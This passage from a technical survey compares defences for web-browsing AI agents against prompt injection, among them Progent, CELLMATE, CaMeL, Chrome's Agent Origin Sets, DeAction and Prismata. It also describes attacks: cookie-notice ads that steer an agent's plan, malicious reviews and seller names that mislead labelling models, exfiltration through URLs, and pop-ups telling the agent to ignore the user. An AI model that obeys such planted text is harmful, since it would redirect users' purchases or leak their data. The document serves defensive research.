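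The guarantee is weaker than that of a policy fixed before the agent reads anything. An attacker cannot add a permission without approval, but she may influence which permissions an update removes. If she could alter the result that gives the user's Slack name, the update might limit messages to her name instead. The solver would accept this update because it adds no permissions, and the agent could then send messages only to her.

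The guarantee also depends on who approves the expansions. Shi and colleagues compared several settings on AgentDojo, where 39.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence:

| How Progent handles expansions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| no updates after the first policy | 2.5% |
| approves all of them | 1.0% |
| asks a careful person, who also reviews the first policy | 0% |

Rejecting all expansions while accepting the other updates was the most secure of the automatic settings.

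The 1.0% rate is the paper's main result, but it doesn't test monotonic confinement, because the solver's check has no effect when the system approves every expansion. The low rate shows that the policy model seldom proposed what attackers wanted. In a separate test, attacks that directly told the model to widen the policy raised the rate only slightly. The 0% rate assumes a reviewer who rejects every dangerous request. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so users would see few requests, but those who approve prompts out of habit could still let an attack through.

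*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that injected text in a tool's result may cause Progent to relax its rules. This criticism is fair when approval is automatic. Rejecting every change that relaxes the rules would prevent this, but then the agent could not finish the to-do list.

On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. Such tools can still mislead a policy model that reads only the user's request and the tool list.

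Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot be applied to agents that click in graphical interfaces. They suggest that future policies might confine clicks to a region of the screen. The semantic gap would be a problem for such policies on a website.

### Choosing from prewritten policies

In CELLMATE, the policy model chooses from policies already written for each site. These policies use the actions named in the site's agent sitemap. Meng and colleagues argue that choosing is easier than writing rules from scratch, which requires a model to predict everything the agent will do. The model receives the user's request and the policies' descriptions, but no web pages. Once the user confirms the selection, it stays fixed until the user changes it.

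To test the selection, the researchers adapted 209 tasks from WebBench, an existing set of web tasks. They added realistic limits, such as a maximum price, and made sure that each request named its site. Two researchers independently recorded the smallest set of policies that would complete each task. They then tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The ranges below run from the worst of the three models to the best:

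| Type of site | Tasks | Correct policies | Correct policies and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 149 | 96.6% to 99.3% | 81.3% to 96.9% |
| Travel | 36 | 94.4% to 100% | 100% |
| Version control, such as GitHub | 24 | 95.8% to 100% | no values needed |

The last column covers only tasks with a value to fill in, such as a spending limit. Retail had 32 of these and travel had five, so one retail task changes the retail score by about three percentage points.

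Meng and colleagues describe three kinds of mistake in choosing policies:

- **Confusing two objects.** A user asked the agent to create a wishlist on the John Lewis site and add a sofa costing less than $300. The model chose a policy for adding items to the shopping cart below a price limit instead of the one for adding them to a list.
- **Granting too much.** Someone who creates a GitHub repository can also set its visibility or add an introductory file. When the policy descriptions did not make these options clear, a model could select policies for actions the user had not requested.
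- **Granting too little.** A user asked the agent to create a board on the fashion site Shein and then rename it. The model granted permission to create the board but not to rename it.

Models also made mistakes with values. When a user asked the agent to add a Dyson hair dryer to the cart and then change the quantity to three, the models often left out the initial quantity.

Eve cannot cause any of these mistakes, because she writes neither the request nor the policies, but she can exploit them. If a model mistakenly lets some agents change delivery addresses, an injected instruction to change the address will work on those agents and fail on the rest. If the model grants too few permissions, the only harm is that the task fails. Alice can correct either mistake if she notices it in the confirmation window.

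Real requests would probably produce more errors. When the two researchers disagreed about a task, they refined the task and its policies, which removed ambiguity that users would leave in. The system also has to predict which sites a task needs. In a separate test, the researchers gave models a task about posting a question on a Sony television's product page, without naming a shop. The models often chose sony.com, but they should have answered that the request did not specify a site.

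CELLMATE's design rejects vague requests and grants no permissions for them. It would reject "purchase a coffee maker" but accept "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon". Alice would therefore have to choose a shop before her agent could look for a bow tie, even if she had hoped the agent would find a shop for her.

### Planning before looking at the screen

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the agent's steps in advance as well as its permissions. A planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes a complete program for the task, which an interpreter then runs. When a step requires reading untrusted text, a quarantined model reads it and returns a value that the program can use but the planning model never receives. The Baya agent follows the same principle with typed site interfaces.

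For example, a plan to email Bob the date of a meeting might open the calendar entry, have the quarantined model extract the date, and call send_email with Bob's address. Malicious text in the entry could change the date in the email, but control-flow integrity means it could not add a second email. The values need separate protection. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the interpreter labels data by its source and checks each tool call against policies that use those labels. The paper recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted version of Python with a simpler language, because Python's features make it hard to prove where information can flow.

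An agent that operates a screen normally looks at it before every action, so planning everything in advance seems impossible. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model instead writes branches for the situations it expects. Each branch has the program observe the screen, check a prediction about it, and act only if the prediction holds. For Alice's task, part of a plan could look like this:

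1. Ask the quarantined model to describe the screen.
2. Check whether the description mentions a cookie notice.
3. If it does, ask for the position of the button that closes the notice, and click there.
4. Otherwise, find the search box and type "bow tie".

Full plans are long. On AgentDojo, where agents have named tools, they averaged 52 lines of code and four branches. Plans for operating a computer averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that did not run.

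Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report that it retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the same agent solved 28% of the same tasks. A benchmark can reset the computer between attempts, but trying again in a real shop doesn't undo the first order, so Alice would end up with two ties if her agent ordered the wrong one first and the right one second.

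Success depended mainly on the planning model, so stronger models may succeed more often. Some tasks will remain impossible because their steps depend on what the agent reads.

### Steering a plan from the page

Eve's review cannot add a step to the plan, so her instruction to post Alice's card details fails. But the plan relies on the quarantined model for many decisions, and that model reads the page. Foerster and colleagues call an attack on these decisions "branch steering".

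In the main example, the attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The plan checks whether a cookie notice is visible, and the quarantined model reports that one is. The program requests the position of the button, receives a point inside the advertisement and clicks it. The click takes the agent to the attacker's website, even though every step followed the plan exactly. Cookie notices are a good target because almost every plan for a web task handles them, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the user asked for.

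The researchers tried two defences. The first compared the quarantined model's answer with the page's DOM. This worked for static Google advertisements, which the DOM labelled as advertising, but failed for interactive ones that replaced this label with a fake cookie frame. The second used another model to check the answer, but that model had difficulty rejecting fake notices without also rejecting legitimate content. In another attack, small changes to an advertisement's pixels misled the quarantined model, and the checks did not detect this either.

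An attacker who can only steer a plan has fewer options than one who controls the agent. She cannot make the agent transfer money if no branch of the plan contains a transfer. But she can change what a step such as "click the button that closes the notice" does, because the step has no fixed effect. For the same reason, Foerster and colleagues left out the policies that CaMeL uses to protect values.

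Checking the requests that the agent's clicks produce would help. CELLMATE blocks visits to unrelated sites no matter how the agent tries to reach them, so it would stop the redirect in the cookie attack. Foerster and colleagues suggest combining their plans with this kind of control. An attack would still succeed if it steered the agent into a click that produced a permitted request, such as adding the wrong tie to the basket.

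### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Google has built one control of this kind into a widely used browser. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), a member of Chrome's security team describes Agent Origin Sets, which limit the websites that Gemini can use during a task. The design has two lists:

- **Read-only origins**, from which Gemini may receive content.
- **Read-writable origins**, where it may also click and type.

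When the planning model proposes a new site, a separate gating function checks whether the site is relevant to the user's task. This function receives no web content, so instructions on a page cannot reach it directly. If a page contains a frame from a site on neither list, Chrome leaves the frame out of what it sends to the model. Chrome also restricts model-generated web addresses to known public ones, because an agent could otherwise leak private data by putting it in an address.

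The function may not be fully protected from web content. An attacker can choose her site's name, and a name such as "bow-tie-checkout" might make the site look relevant to Alice's task.

The version Google first released was simpler and tracked only the read-writable list. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests in early 2026 are consistent with this, since Chrome's agent could read a frame from another site. The tests do not prove that the read-only list was missing, because the researchers had asked about the page's content and the gating function could have classified the frame as relevant.

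For Alice's task, the lists could keep a hijacked agent out of her email and bank accounts. But the agent needs read-write access to the shop to place an order, and that access also lets it use the password page. Meng and colleagues also criticize the two levels of access as too coarse.

Chrome has other protections for actions within a site. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can reject it. To keep injections away from the critic, Chrome shows it only information about the action, without unfiltered web content. For a click, however, that information has to include what the button does, and this description must come from the page or from the planning model, which has read the page. Chrome's agent is also meant to ask the user before completing a purchase or sending a message.

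### What the request leaves out

A policy model can infer from Alice's request for a bow tie that the agent needs to search the shop, fill the basket and place an order. It can also rule out changing her password. Eve can't influence either conclusion. Enforcing them still requires identifying which clicks place orders and which change passwords.

Let S(r) be the set of semantic actions that request r justifies, and let m(p, c) be the action that click c performs on page p. The enforcement layer should allow the click only if

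m(p, c) ∈ S(r).

The request determines S but contains no information about m. Each system therefore gets the terms for its rules from another source:

| System | What its rules refer to | Where the terms come from |
|---|---|---|
| Conseca | commands | the tools' documentation |
| Progent | tools and their arguments | the tools' developers |
| CELLMATE | named requests to a site | the site's developers or trusted outsiders |
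| CaMeL for computers | clicks on described buttons | a model that looks at the screen |
| Agent Origin Sets | websites | the browser |

Google's approach works across the web because the browser can identify every website without help from the site's owner. But the browser has no list of what the buttons on each site do. Rules about content have a similar problem. Villa, Tan and colleagues use a model that decides from the task alone whether an agent needs text from other users or advertisers, but another part of their system has to identify that text.

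Suppose the account page in Alice's shop has three "Save" buttons, one for her password, one for her delivery address and one for her newsletter settings. Her request rules out changing the password, but it doesn't identify which button does that. If nobody has mapped the shop, a program has to find the button from the page, which may contain Eve's text.

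## How page content can influence a policy derived from it

A labelling model could look for the right "Save" button by reading the whole account page, including any text Eve has placed there. Whether this is safe depends on how her text affects the model's output.

### The independence condition

Let t be the user's task, s everything the site's owner put on the page, and a everything attackers put there. A program that derives a policy from the page computes a function f(t, s, a), whose value is the set of permissions the agent receives. The policy is independent of the attacker if, for every t and s and any two attacker texts a and a′,

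f(t, s, a) = f(t, s, a′).

Permissions refer to functions of the site, such as replying to reviews. If they referred to individual buttons, Eve could change the set of permissions by posting a review, because the page would gain another reply button.

One pair of attacker texts that lead to different permissions is enough to show that a policy is not independent of the attacker's text. Testing can't show that a policy is independent, because that requires an argument about every text an attacker could write. One such argument is that the program never receives the attacker's text, as when a policy model reads only the user's request. Villa and Tan similarly call a label "injection-free" if no untrusted content was an input to the decision behind it. Another argument is that the program is ordinary code whose result provably stays the same whatever the attacker writes, such as a rule that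 hides everything in the shop's review box.

Neither argument works for a language model that reads the whole page. The model receives a, and nobody can prove which parts of its input will affect its output. Eve's review may have no effect in any test, but a wording that nobody tried could still change the output.

If a policy is independent of Eve, she cannot choose its mistakes, but the policy can still be wrong. For example, a policy that permits everything is independent of her and gives no protection against her.

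### Granting too much and withholding too much

Suppose a labelling model reads the bow tie's whole product page. If the page contains no text from Eve, the model permits Alice's agent to fill the basket and place an order. Eve could try to cause either of two errors.

- **Granting too much.** Eve's review claims that the shop confirms each order through a reply to that review. If the model believes this, it adds permission to reply to reviews. When the agent follows her other instruction and posts Alice's card details in a reply, the enforcement layer lets the reply through.
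- **Withholding what the task needs.** Eve's review claims that the order button belongs to an advertiser and leads to an outside seller. If the model believes this, it removes permission to place the order, and the agent cannot buy the tie.

The model can make the same errors when it labels content. It might label Eve's review as the shop's own text and show it to the agent, or label the shop's price as an advertisement and hide it.

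Researchers usually treat withholding as the less serious error. Villa and Tan observe that it makes the agent less useful without weakening security, and Nikolić and colleagues, like Iqbal, exclude from their scope attacks that only make a task fail. Treating it as less serious is reasonable if Alice has named the tie she wants, because she gets no tie but loses no money. But if she has left the choice to the agent, Eve can steer the purchase without adding any permissions, by posting her claim under every rival tie so that the agent can order only Eve's.

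A weaker condition would rule out only the first error. If ∅ stands for no attacker text, the condition is

f(t, s, a) ⊆ f(t, s, ∅).

Eve could then remove permissions but not add any. Progent enforces a similar rule by comparing each new policy with the current one. A labelling model cannot make this comparison on a page that already contains Eve's review, because nobody has computed f(t, s, ∅) for that page.

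### Average accuracy and a chosen case

Villa and Tan measure the two errors separately. They compare the set of page elements that the agent may use under a model's labels, M, with the set it may use under a human expert's labels, H:

precision = |M ∩ H| / |M|

recall = |M ∩ H| / |H|

A model with low precision grants too much, and one with low recall withholds too much. Suppose a model allows 200 elements and the expert agrees with 199 of them. Precision is then 99.5%, whether the remaining element is a link to the size guide or the button for replying to Eve. Villa and Tan acknowledge that even with a score of 95% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, one wrong label on a critical element could let an attack through.

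The average is even less informative when there is an attacker, because it describes the model's mistakes on the pages researchers sampled, whereas Eve chooses the page, the button and the wording. If she can access the same labelling model, she can run it on a copy of the page and rewrite her review until the label changes. If each wording had an independent 1% chance of working, 300 attempts would give her a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. She would only have to post that one. Nikolić and colleagues cite *The attacker moves second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that attackers who adapt to a heuristic defence can reliably get past it.

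### Adding a second model

A developer might have a second model check the first and grant a permission only if both agree. If the models compute f₁ and f₂, the combined policy is

f₁(t, s, a) ∩ f₂(t, s, a).

Both sets still depend on a, so combining them doesn't guarantee independence. The two models' errors are likely to be related, because both models read the same review and Eve can write it with both in mind. They are therefore likely to wrongly grant the same permission more often than if their errors were unrelated, in which case a 5% error rate for each model would mean that both did so in only 0.25% of cases. The check also makes withholding easier, because Eve needs to mislead only one model to remove a permission.

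Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, built a checker called DeAction for agents that operate a computer. It examines each action before the agent carries it out:

1. A language model quickly judges whether the action is an obvious step in the user's task. If so, the agent proceeds.
2. Otherwise, a longer analysis looks for planted instructions in the screenshot, works out what the action would do, and compares the likely outcome with the task.
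3. If the action seems off-task, the checker explains the problem to the agent, which proposes another action.

DeAction reduced the attack success rate by more than 90% on an existing benchmark, RedTeamCUA, without reducing the agent's success on ordinary tasks. These results do not establish independence, because the checker uses the same screenshot as the agent. Eve could try to make her reply look like an obvious step in the purchase, so that the quick check approves it and the search for planted instructions never runs. The checker also bases its explanation in the third step on the screenshot, so the explanation could pass some of her text to the agent.

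### Errors without an attacker

Models also misjudge actions when nobody is trying to mislead them. For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators rated the risk of 4,939 actions on 193 websites. Safe actions, such as following a link, had trivial effects. Low-risk actions, such as adding an item to a basket, had minor, reversible effects on the user alone. High-risk actions, such as posting a public review or sending an email, had significant or irreversible effects.

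The researchers then gave models a page and a proposed action and asked for the rating. The table shows the share of high-risk actions that each model recognised from screenshots on two sets of sites. One set contained rarely visited sites, and the other contained social and entertainment sites, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

| Model | Rarely visited sites | Social and entertainment sites |
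|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.0% | 39.0% |
| o3 | 31.2% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.0% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on WebGuard | 86.0% | 66.8% |

GPT-4o-mini did better than the larger models on this measure, but it recognised only 8.6% and 21.3% of low-risk actions, which suggests it overrated the risk of many of them. Training a small model on the annotators' ratings helped a great deal, but the model still missed a third of the high-risk actions on kinds of site it had not seen in training. That is a serious weakness for a policy meant to cover the web. Zheng and colleagues consider even a 95% detection rate too low for payments and legal commitments, because one risky action in 20 would get through.

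Models also overestimated some risks. They often rated clicking a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although the click may only open the next page. They also rated steps in filling out a US passport application as high-risk, although only the final submission had a serious effect. A policy based on these ratings could stop Alice's agent before it reached the order button.

WebGuard's models also don't receive the user's task, so a risk rating alone can't determine whether an action should be allowed. Alice's order, for example, is a purchase with real consequences, but she asked for it. Zheng and colleagues leave that judgement to the user, who can approve, reject or change a risky action.

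Ning and colleagues included the task in a later test with newer models. Three annotators judged whether each of 2,264 actions by computer-operating agents served the user's request, and found that 1,000 did not. Of these, 562 followed an attacker's instructions. The other 438 occurred without an attacker and included mistakes the researchers had deliberately inserted into ordinary runs.

DeAction running on GPT-5.1 Thinking had the best result. It caught 76.8% of the off-task actions, and 89.9% of the actions it flagged were off-task. An older method, InferAct, caught 96.0% when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 48.4% of the actions it flagged were off-task. These figures imply that InferAct also flagged about four in five of the actions that served the request.

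The two studies tested different things, so their scores do not measure progress between 2025 and 2026. Newer models may do better on both tests. Still, a checker that missed nearly a quarter of off-task actions is a weak basis for a policy, even when Eve is not looking for the cases it gets wrong.

### Labelling a page with its text removed

To keep attackers' text away from the labelling model, Nikolić and colleagues tested whether it could place the marks for their masking system using only the page's structure.

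Their software first replaces every piece of text with its length. In their example, the title of a job advert contains an instruction to tell the user to decline the position, but the labelling model receives only "[text:length:79]". The software also replaces image descriptions, file names and the parts of links that users wrote, and it deletes scripts. It keeps the tags, their nesting, and attributes such as class names and IDs.

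Claude Sonnet 4.5 then received the stripped page, a short description of the site and examples of untrusted content. It wrote CSS selectors for the untrusted regions and had further rounds to add any it had missed.

The researchers compared the model's selectors with their own on Booking, Reddit and GitLab. They counted elements with the same tag and class as one type, and accepted a match if one selector marked an element and the other marked its parent or child. The table breaks down all the types that the model or the researchers marked, averaged over three runs.

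| Site | Both marked | Only the model marked | Only the researchers marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% |

The third column shows trusted content that the model would hide, which could make tasks fail. The last column shows untrusted content that it would leave visible. Recalculated as a share of untrusted types alone, the misses are about 7% on Booking and 11% on GitLab. Missing even one type can matter a lot, since all the reviews on a site may have the same type.

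These results are encouraging for a model that could not read the pages, especially on Booking, where the class names are uninformative. But all three sites are popular, and the model may have learned their structure in training. Someone also had to describe each site, for instance by explaining that property owners write the listings on Booking. Describing a site is much less work than writing selectors, but a system for the whole web would need a source for these descriptions.

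### The effect of one wrong label

Nikolić and colleagues did not test these automatic labels under attack. Instead, they repeated their WASP test on GitLab with handmade labels, but deliberately labelled one untrusted element as trusted. That element was the issue description, which contained the attack instructions.

No attack succeeded when the marks were correct, but 6% did with the one wrong label, with a reported uncertainty of 5 percentage points. The rate for the benchmark's prompt-based defence was similar, at 8%, and 12 attacks are too few to show that masking with a wrong label is any better.

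Most attacks still failed after the mistake. The researchers suggest this may be because the agent's prompt still contained a warning about malicious content. The wrong label removed the guarantee, so Alice's protection depended on the model resisting the text. A stronger attack could succeed more often.

The experiment measures what happens after an attacker gets the wrong label she wants, not how likely she is to get it. That likelihood depends on what she can change in the labelling model's input.

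### What the attacker can still change

With the text removed, Eve can no longer tell the labelling model that the reply box is part of checkout. Nikolić and colleagues conclude that attackers cannot manipulate the labelling. This is too strong, because attackers still control some of what remains:

- **Length and number.** Eve decides how long her review is and how many she posts.
- **Formatting.** If the shop allows headings or lists in reviews, she can add tags to the page.
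- **Attributes.** If a site builds an element's ID from a heading that a user typed, the user's words remain in the ID.
- **Class names.** An advertising script that creates its own elements can name their classes. It could call an advertisement "product-description", or write a whole instruction with hyphens instead of spaces.

Eve can do much less with a review's length than with its wording, and a model might never change a label because of the length. But the stripped page still varies with a, so removing the text does not guarantee the independence condition. A defender could get closer to meeting it by also removing the lengths and replacing any attribute value an outsider might have chosen. The defender could instead derive the selectors once, from pages without strangers' text, and reuse them. Text Eve posted later could not change those selectors, although a site redesign could make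 them outdated.

Removing the text also limits what the labelling model can work out. The structure of a page may show which parts strangers wrote, but often only the words show what a button does. On Alice's account page, the three "Save" buttons would all read "[text:length:4]". Unless their class names or IDs showed which was which, the model would need to read some of the surrounding text to find the one that changes her password.

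## Limiting what the labelling model reads

A labelling model has to read some of the text around the three "Save" buttons to find out which one changes Alice's password, but it doesn't need to read the whole account page. Prismata, which Villa and Tan's group at UC Berkeley presented in July 2026, gives the model only the button and the elements that enclose it. An enclosing form called "change-password" is enough to identify the right button, and the model isn't given anything Eve has written elsewhere on the page.

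Villa and Tan wanted a defence that works on ordinary websites whose owners have added no labels. The model's view is narrow, so a "Password" heading helps it label a button only if the heading belongs to an element that encloses the button. They acknowledge that a wider view might make the labels more accurate, but they chose the narrow one to keep attackers' text away from the decision.

### How Prismata sets a permission

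Every element in the DOM has one chain of enclosing elements up to the root of the page. Villa and Tan call the element and this chain together the element's critical path. For the order button in Alice's shop, the path might consist of the page, the product section and the button, and it would not include a review further down the page.

Prismata uses language models at three points:

1. The policy model reads Alice's request, and nothing from the page, and decides which kinds of content her agent needs. Content written by the site's developers is one kind, and content from its users or from outside parties such as advertisers can be excluded separately.
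2. The action gate considers each control the agent could use. It receives Alice's request and the control's critical path, and decides whether using the control is part of the task.
3. A procedure called Biba parsing works its way down the critical path and decides who wrote each element and what the agent may do with it.

The action gate and Biba parsing each give a control e a capability, which can be read-only or read-write. Prismata keeps the lower of the two:

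cap(e) = min(cap_gate(e), cap_Biba(e))

The agent can therefore press the order button only if both steps allow it. Ordinary code removes the content that the policy excludes and rejects any action that exceeds an element's capability.

### Biba's integrity rules

Biba parsing takes its name from Kenneth Biba, who developed rules to protect data on military computers from tampering. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) assigns every program and every piece of data an integrity level, which expresses how far others can trust it. Let I(x) be the level of x. The strictest of the policies in the report has three rules:

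- A program p may read data d only if I(p) ≤ I(d).
- A program p may change data d only if I(d) ≤ I(p).
- A program p may call another program q only if I(q) ≤ I(p).

Suppose a program reads d₁ and then changes d₂. The first two rules give

I(d₂) ≤ I(p) ≤ I(d₁),

so information can reach data at the same level or a lower one, but never a higher one. The inequality holds at every step of a longer chain, so an attacker gains nothing by passing information through several programs.

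An agent that obeyed these rules could not choose a bow tie from its reviews, because if its level were high enough to place orders, it could not read anything as untrustworthy as Eve's review. MITRE also describes a more flexible policy, the low-water mark, which lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trusted data it has read. The agent could then read the review but would lose its permission to order, as it would under the rule of thumb that David C repeats. The MITRE report acknowledges that a program can lock itself out of changing data it needs, and that the only remedy is to restart it.

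Prismata applies the idea to the labelling, not the agent. Its decision about an outer element never depends on text from the elements inside it. After labelling, the agent may read a review that Prismata marked read-only and still place an order.

Biba's rules also assume that somebody outside the system has assigned the levels, and MITRE notes that the protection is only as good as this assignment. Nobody has assigned levels to the elements of Alice's shop, so a language model has to assign them by reading the page. Biba's proof does not establish whether the model's labels are right.

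### Labelling from the top down

Biba parsing starts at the root of the page and moves inward one element at a time. When the model labels an element, Prismata shows it that element and the ones that enclose it, but hides the element's contents and neighbours. Prismata locks the label before revealing the next element.

Some elements, such as a section called "customer-reviews", indicate that they contain strangers' content. Villa and Tan call these structural cues. When the model finds one, everything inside that element inherits the untrusted label, and the model reads no further.

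The method depends on sites having such cues. Villa and Tan expect most sites to have them, because accessibility standards call for headings before the content they describe, and developers often give descriptive names to the elements that hold inserted content. Search engines also rank pages with a clear structure higher.

### Three cases on the bow-tie page

Suppose Eve has written a review of the bow tie and also sells her own ties through the shop. A simplified DOM tree of the product page could look like this:

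```
page
├── section "product"
│   ├── price: $42
│   └── button "Place order"
├── section "customer-reviews"
│   └── review, labelled with the title Eve typed
│       ├── text of Eve's review
│       └── button "Reply"
└── panel, labelled with Eve's seller name
    └── button "Message"
```

The path to "Place order" contains only the shop's own elements. Neither the action gate nor Biba parsing reads any of Eve's content before deciding on this button, so nothing she writes can change the button's capability. Villa and Tan call this Case 1. It satisfies the independence condition and also prevents Eve from removing the permission, which she might be able to do if a model read the whole page.

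The "Reply" button is an example of Case 2. The text of Eve's review is beside the button and not on its path, but her title is on the path because the shop copies it into the label of the enclosing element. If the title is "Reply here to confirm your order", the action gate might treat replying as part of the purchase. But Biba parsing reaches "customer-reviews" first and makes everything in that section read-only before it reads any of Eve's text. The lower capability applies.

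In Case 2, Biba parsing sets a ceiling that Eve cannot raise. She may still influence the gate's decision, but this doesn't matter as long as the ceiling is read-only. If Alice had asked her agent to reply to a review, the ceiling would have to be read-write, and of the two checks, only the gate could then stop the agent from using a particular reply button.

The "Message" button is in Case 3. Eve's seller name is on the path, and nothing above it indicates that a stranger wrote it. Both steps read her words before deciding, so a name such as "Order confirmation desk" could mislead both.

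| Button | Action gate | Biba parsing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place order | read-write, without Eve's text | read-write, without Eve's text | read-write |
| Reply | Eve may influence it | read-only, without Eve's text | read-only |
| Message | Eve may influence it | Eve may influence it | no guarantee |

The labels may be correct even in Case 3, because a model can reason properly about text that includes an attack. If they are wrong, the damage stays local, since Eve's seller name can affect controls inside her panel but not the order button. Villa and Tan say Prismata handles this case with conventional checks and a cautious policy.

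### Getting around the enforcement

An attacker who cannot mislead the two labelling steps might still try to bypass the layer that enforces the labels. Villa and Tan argue that this is impossible because the agent can choose only from a fixed list of actions. Each action specifies a page element, none runs arbitrary code, and the enforcement layer checks every action before it reaches the browser.

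Some actions on the list don't refer to an element, such as going back or switching tabs. In one set of tests, the list also included an action that opens any web address the agent writes. No element has a capability that could forbid such an address, so the enforcement layer would need a separate rule to do so.

This gap matters because an address can carry stolen data. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 attacker goals, five of which require the agent to put private information into an address and open it. A limit on which sites the agent may visit, like the one in Chrome, would close much of the gap.

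The argument also covers only permissions, so if the agent has to read the reviews, Eve could still persuade it to order the wrong tie.

### A survey of 5,664 pages

Prismata's guarantee is most useful if Case 3 is rare. To find out how rare it is, Villa and Tan collected one page from each of 2,832 popular domains in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and another 2,832 pages from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks that people carried out on real websites.

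A language model then marked every element that came from a user, a hosted party such as a seller, or an external source such as an advertisement. A second model read the path from the root to each of these elements and looked for the first sign that untrusted content was about to begin. This produced 90,408 paths to untrusted content, which the researchers narrowed down in three steps:

| Paths to untrusted content | Number | Share |
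|---|---|---|
| All | 90,408 | 100% |
| With a control inside the untrusted content | 1,086 | 1.2% |
| With such a control and no cue before it | 94 | 0.10% |
| With such a control, no cue, and not an ordinary link | 15 | 0.017% |

The first step removes most of the paths because strangers' content is usually plain text or an image, with nothing to click or fill in. The researchers defined controls broadly to include links, form fields, editable regions and anything with a click handler. The second step removes the controls that Biba parsing should catch in Case 2, and the third assumes that following a link is harmless.

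The last figure is about one in 6,000 of the places where strangers' content appears. Most of those places could never have helped Eve gain control of a button, so the figure is not her chance of success. Among the 1,086 places with a control inside, 8.7% had no cue, and 1.4% had no cue and were not ordinary links. Neither percentage measures how often an agent would use such a control during a task.

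The 94 paths without a cue affect at most 1.7% of the pages in the survey, and the final 15 affect at most 0.3%. The actual shares could be lower because one page can contain several such paths.

Eve needs only one weak control on a site that people send agents to, and she can look for it before she writes anything. If the seller panel in Alice's shop has no cue, it probably has none on any page built from that template. The survey labelled only one page from each Common Crawl domain, so it cannot show how many sites have a weak control somewhere.

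### Errors in the survey's labels

Villa and Tan checked some pages by hand while refining the first model's instructions, but relied on the two models to label the full set. An error rate of one in a thousand would affect about 90 of the 90,408 paths, nearly as many as the 94 without a cue. Errors could change the result in either direction. The most worrying error would be the first model missing strangers' content because it looks so much like the site's own. Such content would probably also lack a cue, but it would never be counted.

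The second model's job was also easier than Biba parsing. It looked for a cue above content that another model had already marked as untrusted. During a real task, the labelling model has to recognise the cue without seeing what follows. The survey could therefore count a section name like "community-picks" as a cue even though the labelling model might overlook it.

The choice of pages is another source of uncertainty. Common Crawl does not log in to websites or run their scripts, so its half of the survey would contain few account pages and few script-inserted advertisements, both of which matter a great deal for Alice. The Mind2Web half should represent them better because it records people using interactive pages.

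### Links that change something

When reducing the 94 paths to 15, Villa and Tan assume that sites follow the convention that a GET request, such as opening a link, changes nothing. The attacks they aim to prevent do not include links to other sites.

Many sites do not follow the convention. Khodayari and Pellegrino, in *The State of the SameSite*, examined 6,951 requests that changed something on the thousand most popular sites and found that 721 (10.3%) used GET. They also found that attackers could exploit 1.5% of the sensitive requests that normally used POST by sending them as GET requests, on sites including PayPal. A link in one of Eve's reviews could trigger a change on such a site even if the site's own page used a button. The measurements date from 2021 or earlier, so practice may have improved.

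These percentages show that the assumption fails on some large sites, and an attacker would look for those sites. Nearly all links only open pages, so the percentages do not mean that one link in ten is dangerous.

In 57 of the 79 paths that the researchers removed in this step, the control was a standard HTML link, to which the convention applies. In the other 22, it was some other element that the developer had described as a link for screen readers. A script often decides what happens when someone clicks such an element, and it can send any request. If all 22 stayed in the count, 37 paths would remain instead of 15.

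### Trials with pop-ups

For their main trials, Villa and Tan adapted an attack from Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*. In that study, agents clicked on malicious pop-ups in 86% of cases on average, and telling them to ignore pop-ups did not help. The Berkeley version inserts a pop-up into pages from WebArena and tries to get the agent to click through to a malicious website. It comes in three forms:

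- Shortcut offers to complete the task with a single click.
- Fake Completion claims that the task is already finished.
- Ignore Instruction tells the agent to disregard what the user asked for.

The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of a model from March 2026. The researchers ran each experiment three times and reported the averages:

| Pop-up | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Prismata | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, Prismata |
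|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| Fake Completion | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Ignore Instruction | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| Average with a pop-up | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |

The fall from 85.5% to 0.7% is too large to be due to chance. Prismata also restored most of the utility that the agent lost under attack, so it did not stop the attacks merely by stopping the agent. Without an attack, it lowered utility by 3.3 percentage points. This drop is small in absolute terms, but because the undefended agent already failed at most tasks, it means that the agent completed about one-ninth fewer tasks.

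In these trials, an attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content, for example by clicking a link or filling in a form. Villa and Tan justify this strict standard by noting that attackers still use browser exploits that need only one click. The standard makes the undefended agent look somewhat worse than it would if success required stealing data or money.

Prismata neutralised the pop-up, either by removing it or by making it read-only, in 93.1% of cases on average and in 88.4% for Shortcut. The agent sometimes ignored a pop-up that Prismata had missed, so the low attack success rate is partly due to the agent.

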